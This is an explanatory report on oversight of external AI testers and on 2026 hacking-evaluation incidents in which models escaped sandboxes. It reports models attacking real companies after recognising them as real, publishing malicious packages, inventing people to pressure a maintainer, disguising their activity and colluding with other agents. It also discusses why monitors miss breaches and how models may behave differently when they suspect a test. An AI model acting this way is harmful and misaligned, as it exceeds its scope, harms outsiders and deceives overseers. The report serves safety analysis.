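# Compliance, conflicts of interest and oversight among third-party AI testers

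## Who tests AI systems from outside, and under what conditions

In third-party AI testing, people outside the company that built an AI system examine it, usually to find out whether it is dangerous. Developers such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) test their own models before release and also give some outside organizations early access to run separate tests. Any such organization, whether a company, a non-profit or a government institute, is an *external tester*.

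On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House document promising, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). These testers handle models that can break into computers, often before anyone knows how well the models can do it. They get access on the understanding that they will keep the test inside the environment built for it and keep the developer's secrets. It is unclear whether they keep to those terms, what might tempt them to break them, and who would notice if they did.

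### Government institutes, non-profits and companies

The best-known government tester is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), set up in November 2023. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry and not a regulator. It tests models before release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to demand a model and depends on developers' goodwill.

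Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The name changed because an executive order has federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives its remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and leading unclassified tests for national-security risks such as hacking and chemical weapons. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026),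 an Associated Press (AP) report published by ABC News, says the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. If they are right, a tester with no commercial ties can still have a reason to please the White House.

Among the non-profits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) specialises in testing how far models can carry out AI research on their own, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Transluce, a non-profit that does research, has a head of governance who also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of testers. Among the companies, Irregular is a cybersecurity firm that builds hacking tests and runs them for developers. Accenture is a consulting firm whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic under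 a partnership that Anthropic announced in September 2026. Scale AI has written a chemistry test with CAISSI and run about 30 models through it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

A tester's legal form is a poor guide to its independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and model access. A non-profit that relies on a developer for access may be less independent by that definition than a paid firm with a guaranteed right to publish. A *conflict of interest* is a financial or personal tie that gives a tester a reason to reach or withhold a particular finding, and all three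 kinds of tester can have one.

### What testers do, and why the test is a hazard

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do at its best. *Red-teaming* means attacking a system or trying to make it misbehave, for example by rewording a forbidden request until the model answers it. Some testers assess the developer instead of the model, checking whether its safety procedures are sound and its staff follow them. In an *embedded assessment*, outside testers work inside the developer with access close to that of its employees. NPR reports that Accenture's partnership with Anthropic is the field's first such arrangement.

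The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. A tester may repeat the developer's own tests, check the reasoning that leads from the results to a claim of safety, or try to reach the same conclusion by its own methods. It may also supply expertise that the developer lacks, such as in biosecurity, which makes it more like a contractor than a checker. One organisation can do all of this for the same client.

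Released models run behind *safeguard classifiers*, programs that watch a model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited uses such as writing malware. A tester who leaves the classifiers on measures the model and its filter together. If an attack then fails, nobody can tell whether the model lacked the skill or the filter stopped it, and somebody may later find a way round the filter. Developers therefore let testers run many hacking evaluations with the classifiers reduced or off. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this is safe only if the test is properly contained. (The models in the incidents that Anthropic describes there still had their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack even that.)

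Such a test is usually a *capture-the-flag exercise*. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network, and the model tries to break in by any method that works. The exercise rewards persistence and ingenuity in getting around obstacles. Testers repeat it many thousands of times, so even rare misbehaviour has a fair chance of appearing.

Containment also has to withstand the hacking skill being tested. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test yet, which simulates the network of a fictional research company. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the previously unused test in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Nothing suggests that the model left the simulation. But the pace of progress had surprised the institute,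 and a tester who underestimates a model's skill can also underestimate the containment it needs.

### The usual safety conditions

A *safety condition* is a requirement placed on a test to prevent harm. Developers set most of the conditions now in use and, as Adan and colleagues note, decide who gets access to a model and in what form. In summer 2026, after models under test had reached real computers on the internet, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a written list of practices, which it published in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced a review of its own terms. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, which are models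 that act on their own through software tools. CISA meant the practices particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

The other conditions depend most on isolation. The tester runs the model's actions in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them from reaching anything outside. Under Anthropic's practices, the sandbox connects only to the interface used to access the model, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. The tester should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, to find weaknesses. The three US agencies would allow connections to a strict list of network addresses through a monitored gateway. Some tests need internet access. UK AISI deliberately left it on in a July 2026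 hacking evaluation so that the agents could fetch tools as a human attacker would. Developers usually set the isolation requirements for the firms they hire, while UK AISI set them for its own test, but in both cases the tester builds and maintains the sandbox.

*Scope* is the set of systems and actions allowed in a test. The organisations have to agree on it and make sure it is in the prompt, because the model does not see the contract. Anthropic wants every prompt to name the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the sandbox leaks, but a claim becomes false, and a model that relies on it may mistake real systems for part of the exercise. Testers should also confirm that the task is solvable, since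 agents that cannot reach their target tend to look elsewhere. Responsibility for scope can be split. In the tests that Irregular hosted for Anthropic, Anthropic supplied the prompt and Irregular chose the fictional target.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to accounts and systems. The developer issues the tester a key to the model, which the tester should store outside the sandbox, where the model cannot read it. The US agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task needs and, after an incident, revoking any credential it has obtained. If the agent obtained an outsider's password, that outsider may have to revoke it, despite never having heard of the test.

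Monitoring depends on the *transcript*, the full record of a run, including the model's reasoning where it is visible, its actions and the replies it got. Anthropic asks testers to have a program follow the reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and to tell that program the test's scope so that it can recognise a breach. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the agencies' list, which includes keeping monitors and logs out of the agents' reach and planting "canaries" that reveal when an agent has left its bounds. The tester normally monitors the run, though the developer may hold transcripts too. Anthropic concedes that before the summer it watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

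A stopping rule specifies which event ends a run and who can end it. For Anthropic, a breach of scope is enough, and the monitor should end the exercise and alert a human. The agencies would also have a shutdown policy in case the monitor fails or someone tampers with it, and would restart only once senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. Either the tester or the developer can stop a run, the tester by shutting down the environment and the developer by cutting off the model.

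Incident notice is the duty to tell others when something has gone wrong. The agencies have defined the triggering event, a "control incident", as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. They recommend telling affected outsiders, and telling the government about near-misses as well. The duty would naturally belong in the contract between developer and tester, but contracts may cover it only briefly. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop called for stronger provisions on incident notice and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, although they were discussing AI systems in general, not just tests.

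Confidentiality covers the information people take away from a test, whether in memory or in files. An *information control* is a limit on who may see, copy, keep or publish sensitive material from a test. The developer sets it and the tester's staff must follow it. The Frontier Model Forum holds that assessors should show they can handle privileged access before they receive any. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) says that in April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had reached its restricted Mythos model through a vendor's environment, but it does not establish that the vendor broke a rule. Unlike the other conditions, confidentiality can also be used to suppress unwelcome findings, because a clause that stops testers from publishing attack methods can stop them from publishing those findings too.

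### Three ways a condition fails

Breaches that look the same from outside can have different causes. Sometimes nobody has made the condition clear. In the British tests of July 2026, the prompt listed the networks in scope, but no one told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet, which the institute identifies as a possible contributing cause of what followed. Sometimes the tester accepts a condition but fails to carry it out. Irregular meant its exercises for OpenAI to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them some. A tester may also knowingly disregard a condition it could have kept, for example by skipping the sandbox check to meet a deadline or by letting an uncleared colleague use the model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of the summer's incidents describe no case in which a tester did this.

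In real cases, it can be hard to tell whether a condition was unclear or somebody failed to carry it out. Anthropic attributes its incidents at Irregular both to a "misunderstanding" between the two organisations and to a misconfiguration that neither knew about. If they had different ideas about whether the network should be closed, the condition was unclear. If both wanted it closed and a setting was wrong, somebody failed to carry out the condition. One Claude model also kept attacking after recognising that its target was probably real, but that is evidence about the model's conduct, not the tester's good faith.

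The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better drafting fixes an unclear condition, and checks before and during the run catch one that the tester has failed to carry out. Neither does much about a tester who breaks a condition on purpose, because that tester may also run the monitor and keep the logs. Someone other than the tester has to check for deliberate breaches, and testers who are caught have to face consequences.

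### What licensing settles

Licensing, authorisation and accreditation determine who may test. An authority examines an applicant's competence, security and outside ties, admits some applicants and can later exclude them. That would be a real change from current practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues for accreditation because safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select. The Frontier Model Forum regards accreditation standards as being at an early stage. One version of the idea is the *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a body that a state designates to verify AI systems against set criteria. But a licence reflects only the tester's condition when it was granted. It doesn't show how each test is run, such as whether anyone checked the sandbox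 beforehand or whether the monitor was on, or whether the report contains what the tester found. Irregular, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen as a partner, would quite likely have passed a competence check. An authority can write duties about individual tests into the licence, but it then needs a way to learn whether the holder performs them. This is the job of an *oversight body*, an institution that supervises the testers.

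### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence about how testers behave can establish different things. Incident reports prove that a failure happened and often explain how, but the organisations involved usually write them, and they omit incidents that nobody noticed. Test logs are closer to the event and can show what a model did and how quickly a monitor reacted, but they seldom show what the developer and tester had agreed beforehand. Leaks show that an information control failed somewhere. Trials of confidential access can show whether a control is workable among people who have consented to it.

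Contracts and disclosures document ties and restrictions, but the existence of a tie does not prove that it biased a finding. Incentive models predict how a tie would affect a self-interested tester. Their conclusions are only as good as their assumptions about what testers want and what others can observe. Research on older inspection industries provides actual measurements, including experiments with the *back-check*, in which someone else repeats part of an inspection to see whether the first inspector reported correctly. Applying those results to AI requires an argument that the two settings are alike in the relevant respects. Standards and laws show what testers owe and to whom, and whether anyone has the power to check that they comply.

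## Incident reports from tests that reached real systems

Most of the public evidence about testers losing control of a test dates from the second half of 2026. The disclosures began on 21 July, when OpenAI said that its models had escaped from an internal test involving no outside testers and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The news prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking evaluations, and its findings involved Irregular, the security firm that had built some of them. Within days, UK AISI also had an incident, in a test it had designed and run itself.

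### Anthropic's incidents at Irregular

Anthropic started its review on 23 July with 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding the first suspicious transcripts, and by 24 July it had identified three incidents across six runs. It notified Irregular and the three victims on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

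In each incident, Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but machines in Irregular's environment were online. The prompt also did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company it had been told to attack, so it found a real company of the same name online and broke into that one. In all four, the model realised that the company was real and carried on. Anthropic reported in July that the model had extracted credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which is worse than the July account suggested.

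A single run with Claude Mythos 5 affected many more outsiders. The model published a malicious software package on the public registry for Python code, where it stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that vendor's live database. The registry's security systems removed the package. The model was preparing another package when the session timed out.

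In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real. Anthropic treated this as a hopeful sign in July. But when Anthropic later re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack more often than not, so the original stop may have been luck.

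Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the intrusions when they happened, and the two companies that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected them either. The earliest of the three incidents dates to April, so about three months passed before anyone found it. The package registry reacted much faster than Anthropic or Irregular, but nothing suggests that it knew it was dealing with a safety test.

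A fourth incident took place in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic's July search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company found them in August, about seven months after the incident, while gathering material for METR, which it had asked to review the case. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It has published little about the harm done in January beyond a preliminary judgement that the incident was no worse than the others. All four incidents took place in evaluations built by the same partner.

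### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, arguably with good reason. In September, it withdrew much of that assessment and conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness in its models as well as the open network, based mostly on evidence from the Mythos 5 run. Its researchers showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. When the researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the target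 was real, the model said more often that the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

This revision moves some of the responsibility from Irregular's environment to Anthropic's own product, which makes it more believable than one in the opposite direction would have been. It doesn't clear Irregular, since Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been as isolated as intended. Anthropic also accepts that both companies could have checked the internet connections beforehand and reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

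Anthropic re-ran the Mythos 5 transcript from points close to harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder. The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so even a clear sentence about scope at the top of the prompt could easily have stopped working during a run, although Anthropic tested only short gaps and not whole runs.

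### Cases at other developers

Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case on 29 July, two days after Anthropic alerted Irregular. Isolation had failed here too, and according to OpenAI, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. One model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate the site. When OpenAI published its account on 4 August, Irregular had identified no impact beyond the site's data. OpenAI did not say when the run took place, so it is unclear how long the incident took to detect.

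Meta learned of its case from Irregular too, a spokesperson told Gizmodo. On 6 August, the company disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked a third-party service, which it did not name (The Next Web, 2026). Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. Irregular described the attack as not severe, but outsiders cannot check that from Meta's first statement.

OpenAI learned indirectly of a breach involving its models. Its account of a different, internal breach led a competitor to search its own logs, the competitor told the tester, and the tester then told OpenAI. It is unclear when anyone would have found these cases without the Hugging Face incident.

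### One issue or several

Irregular gave its own account in *Addressing Recent Incidents* on 14 August. The company maintains that all the later disclosures refer to the same underlying issue, which a customer had first made public on 30 July. It says the issue came from a single evaluation scenario and that the cases are not materially separate incidents.

The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company. They usually check that such a name is unused, but this time they missed a little-known real domain. The model's instructions included the simulated target's internal addresses, and in most runs it stayed there. In a handful of runs, models targeted the real domain, and one went to another site with a similar name, where it collected credentials that someone had posted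 publicly. Irregular says this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

This explanation fits part of the record well. The name collision appears in both Anthropic's account of the Opus 4.7 runs and OpenAI's account, and Irregular confirms that the incident involved several customers. If the explanation is correct, much of what looked like separate failures at competing developers was one mistake that several models encountered, and one company may have suffered most of the attacks.

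A single scenario with a shared name doesn't explain the other incidents. Anthropic states that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and neither the malicious package nor the scan of 9,000 targets involved a shared name. The models also reached the internet in different ways. The test environment in the Opus 4.7 runs had direct internet access, whereas Mythos 5 used credentials it found inside the exercise. A common fault in Irregular's network settings could still have caused all the incidents, but it would have to extend beyond one scenario.

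Irregular may have meant only that the disclosures OpenAI and Meta made after 30 July concern the name collision Anthropic had already described, which would be correct. On that reading, though, its post leaves out two of Anthropic's three incidents, including the one that reached 15 systems. The post also predates Anthropic's disclosure of the January case.

Security specialists criticised the post on similar grounds in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared root cause does not turn several incidents into one. He also noticed that Irregular had offered three explanations for the name collision: a human oversight, a domain too obscure to find, and the general risk that someone registers a matching domain after the test is built. One of Irregular's proposed remedies,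 rechecking names continuously, would fix only the last of these. Irregular also said it had no evidence of a breach at a customer, but "customer" here means the AI developers, not the companies that the models attacked.

Woodward's broader complaint, which seems fair, was that an outside reader could not disprove anything in the post because it gives no dates, no count of incidents and no named person responsible for the corrections. The Record's article is wrong, however, to fault Irregular for not saying whether it had notified the affected third parties, because Irregular's post says that it made sure they were notified.

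Nobody has published a total number of incidents or victims across Irregular's clients. The company declined to say whether the problem had affected any clients beyond those already known, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular's intent is also unclear. The company writes that internet access was available unintentionally, but it also defends controlled internet access as sometimes critical to a realistic test. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and OpenAI says that the tests were meant to be isolated. The published accounts would fit either a setting that was simply wrong or a connection that someone at Irregular opened for a legitimate reason in one test and left open in others.

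### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In UK AISI's case, the internet connection was open by design. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in about one in five of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos 5 rate isn't comparable with Irregular's 1 in 10,000, because UK AISI's agents all had internet access from the start, while Irregular does not say how many of its simulations had a working connection.

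In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a real maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems to pick up.

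The agents also influenced one another. One left public notes offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. When a tester runs several developers' models side by side with internet access, one model can therefore build on another's breach, a problem that did not appear in Irregular's published cases.

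The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI's technical report says that "to the best of our knowledge" no real-world harm resulted, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). According to a figure in the report, which Willison also transcribes, a suspicious outsider tried out the malicious code, and the agent briefly had access to this person's sandbox. The finding of no harm therefore depends a little on whether that access counts as harm. The outsider's caution prevented anything worse, and UK AISI itself says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, because people were vigilant.

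On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Within minutes, staff began to review the agent's activity. They found the malicious code, declared an incident and ended every run, and had isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. The response to the alert was fast, but the unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July, so some of it may have gone unseen for as long as three days. The alert came from general security monitoring because no system monitored the evaluation itself for breaches of scope, so an agent whose traffic looked more ordinary might have continued for longer.

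UK AISI's technical report lists the missing rules on internet use as one of five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute had not thought such rules necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend. It acknowledges that it had also judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities grew. A misconfigured prompt made the problem worse in some runs by leading the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going beyond its scope. Agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs, so the prompt was not the whole cause.

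iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which one agent concluded that GitHub, the website that hosts the open-source project, was probably real. The agent then appears to have concluded that the developers on it were part of the exercise anyway. Telling the model which systems were real would therefore not have been enough, and it also needed a rule that people outside the range were off limits.

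UK AISI informed OpenAI on 3 August and the public the next day, after notifying GitHub. The Record compared the institute's technical report favourably with Irregular's post because the institute named the models, counted the incidents, gave detection times and committed to an independent review.

### Moving the test into a simulation

UK AISI later tested for similar behaviour in a fully simulated scenario. On 28 September it reported results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested with the cyber classifiers again switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against targets outside its scope. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

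In the new design, the institute can measure such attacks, which in July would have been incidents with real victims, and repeat them often enough to calculate a rate. This looks like a clear improvement in safety, and it doesn't depend on the model obeying a rule.

A model may behave differently if it suspects that a test is simulated. Anthropic faced this problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulated exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so it is uncertain what they would do to a real target. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better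 because of better training or because they have become more aware of being evaluated.

Configuration mistakes also happen in simulated tests. In the Zero Energy test, an error in a simulated router gave the models a better starting position than the designers had planned, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). UK AISI disclosed the error among the caveats to its results. The easier start matters to anyone relying on the result, but there is no sign that the error exposed anyone outside the test.

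### Comparing the two testers

| | Irregular | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Type of tester | Commercial | Public |
| Main failure | Isolation not carried out, and possibly never clearly agreed | Rules for using the internet never made clear |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, from old transcripts | The institute's security team |
| Time to detection | About three months for the April incident and seven for the January one; unknown for OpenAI and Meta | Up to three days |
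| Who disclosed | Clients, from 30 July; Irregular on 14 August | The institute, on 4 August |

UK AISI, the public tester, did better at detection and disclosure than Irregular, the commercial one, but one case of each kind is weak evidence about public and commercial testers in general. The two cases also differed in ways unrelated to diligence. UK AISI ran its own test on its own systems, so its security team was the obvious party to watch the traffic. In Irregular's case, one company wrote the prompt and another built the environment, and each could assume the other had checked the connection. Irregular also says it timed its post to follow its customers' public statements. UK AISI had no paying customers to wait for, though it depended on the developers for access to their models.

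Most of the failures fit two of the three ways in which a condition can fail, because the condition was either unclear or not carried out. Irregular did not carry out the isolation that OpenAI, at least, understood it to have promised. Anthropic's prompts left scope unclear, and so did UK AISI's instructions about the internet. UK AISI's misconfigured prompts were a failure to carry out its own design. But its decision to leave the internet open was neither kind of failure. UK AISI had considered the risk and accepted it, and that judgement went out of date as the models improved. Clearer drafting wouldn't have corrected this, and a check of the settings would have found everything as planned. UK AISI needed to make the decision again for each new generation of models. It has since said that staff must actively justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

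### Whether any tester broke a condition knowingly

None of these reports shows a tester knowingly disregarding a condition. UK AISI chose to leave the internet on and the classifiers off, but it says developers allow it to disable the classifiers as a trusted partner. Neither its account nor OpenAI's mentions a term forbidding internet access. Anthropic writes that neither it nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration, though its claim about Irregular presumably relies on what Irregular told it.

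The absence of such evidence doesn't prove much, because nobody wrote these reports to determine who was at fault. Anthropic says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", in which investigators look for weaknesses in a process and avoid blaming people. This makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes, but a report can then leave out the facts that separate an oversight from a shortcut, such as who last checked the connection and whether anyone had raised doubts about it. Irregular says evaluations typically have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. That time pressure could lead someone to skip a check, though Irregular doesn't say that anyone did.

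The parties may also have legal reasons to be cautious. The Record points out that the intrusions could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when it asked whether law enforcement had contacted them. A company facing those questions has little reason to volunteer that an employee knew the network was open. An investigator would need the configuration history, internal messages and interviews with staff at both the developer and the tester to find out whether any employee knew.

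### METR's reviews and the missing cases

METR may be able to do some of this. Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently, and UK AISI said in August that it was still working out the scope of a separate review with METR. No findings from either review appear to be public as of early December 2026.

Two other METR publications are easy to confuse with these reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from that risk report and did not investigate the incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also published a long study in November of how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which is separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking cases.

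The detailed accounts still come from the organisations whose tests went wrong, and most press reports build on them. Anthropic has not named the companies its models attacked, which protects them but prevents anyone from asking them what happened. It has released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can examine one of the seven runs themselves. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing corrections to its own account, and those corrections show why such checks are needed. Within about two months of the July report, it had raised the number of incidents, changed its explanation of the cause and added deleted records to the harm.

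Undiscovered cases are a bigger gap. A tester with no reported incidents may have contained its tests well, or it may not have searched its logs. Anthropic's first scan missed a case that was found only in a second review of the records. Irregular has said nothing about its other clients, which leaves a similar gap. Because the known incidents are only those that someone found and chose to publish, they can't be used to calculate a failure rate for testers or to show which testers are safest.

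That choice may become harder. In September, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that UK AISI had not been given the newest Claude model before its release. Whether or not the July incident was the reason, other testers will have noticed that the institute published an unusually frank report and soon afterwards did not receive a model it would normally expect to test.

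## What test logs show about monitoring and containment

If testers have had incidents that nobody noticed, the evidence is probably in transcripts that they or the developers already hold. Some organisations have now searched theirs. METR (2026) wrote at the end of August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller account. Such a result is more reassuring the more likely the search was to find an incident if there had been one, but that likelihood is hard to establish for hacking tests.

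### Why breaches look like the exercise

Guessing passwords or copying a user database is suspicious on an ordinary company network, but a model in a hacking test is supposed to do these things. When Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company, it was doing what it had spent hours trying to do to the fictional target. The main difference was who owned the machine, which a list of commands doesn't show.

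Irregular says that existing monitoring products and most classifiers flag most of a model's legitimate attacks, so a useful monitor has to account for how the particular test works. The incidents usually came hundreds of turns in, so a reviewer who read only the opening of a transcript would see a normal exercise. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions before it found the real company.

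Irregular's incident rate is fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but incidents can still occur regularly because the company runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. At exactly 1 in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 simulations would have about a 39% chance of at least one incident, though the true rate may be lower.

Anthropic had the same difficulty when it tested its commercial safeguard classifiers on the first three incidents. The classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text), probably because the instructions describe an offensive exercise. When the researchers had the classifiers judge only the model's actions, each one flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many before the model reached the internet. These safeguards would have blocked the incidents, as Anthropic says, but they would also have blocked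 the legitimate test.

### The base-rate problem

When incidents are rare, even a monitor that catches all of them can produce mostly false alarms. Anthropic first counted six bad runs in 141,006. If a monitor caught all six and wrongly flagged 1% of the other runs, reviewers would receive 1,410 false flags and 6 real ones, so only about 0.4% of the flags would be real. Both error rates are assumptions for illustration. For half the flags to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 run in 23,500.

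A monitor that judges every action separately has even less room for error. The Opus 4.7 transcript contains more than 2,000 actions. If such a monitor wrongly flagged 1 action in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 18% of runs of that length.

Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic reports a similar problem in its training work, where human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives and left those environments in use for too long. False alarms from a live monitor also end legitimate runs. If the monitor tends to stop the runs in which the model attacks most effectively, the test will make the model look weaker than it is.

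Reading a random sample avoids false alarms but easily misses rare events. Anthropic has said that before the summer it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts. If the sample had been 5% of these runs (again an assumption), or about 7,050 transcripts, the chance of including at least one of the six bad ones would have been 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have had to read about 39% of the runs, or about 55,000 transcripts, and they would still have needed to recognise the attack.

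Sampling works much better for finding the open network that made the attacks possible than for finding the attacks themselves, because a wrong setting can affect many runs that end harmlessly. If 5% of runs had a working internet connection, checking 60 randomly chosen runs would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The real share is not public. Testers should probably check their containment first and treat the search for bad behaviour as a backup.

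### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic's July review used an agentic search, in which an AI agent has some freedom to choose where to look. The company chose this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed the set of transcripts that included the January incident.

The error seems to have been more in choosing which runs to search than in reading them. This is worrying because a careful review of the wrong runs looks just as thorough. Anthropic found the gap only because it was preparing to show its records to METR.

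For the second search, Anthropic collected roughly 481 million transcripts. They included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, as well as many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training runs, and logs from subagents, which are agents that a model delegates work to. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

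This makes it less likely that Anthropic's own records contain another incident as serious as the known ones, but it doesn't show how often the search misses incidents. Finding the four known cases again is a weak test, because the people who designed the scan already knew what those cases looked like. The first stage would drop any transcript without a visible trace of internet access, and the published result leaves out less severe cases. The second stage also depended on Anthropic's own model, and a model reviewing transcripts can be misled by the reasoning in them, as one of the monitors described below was.

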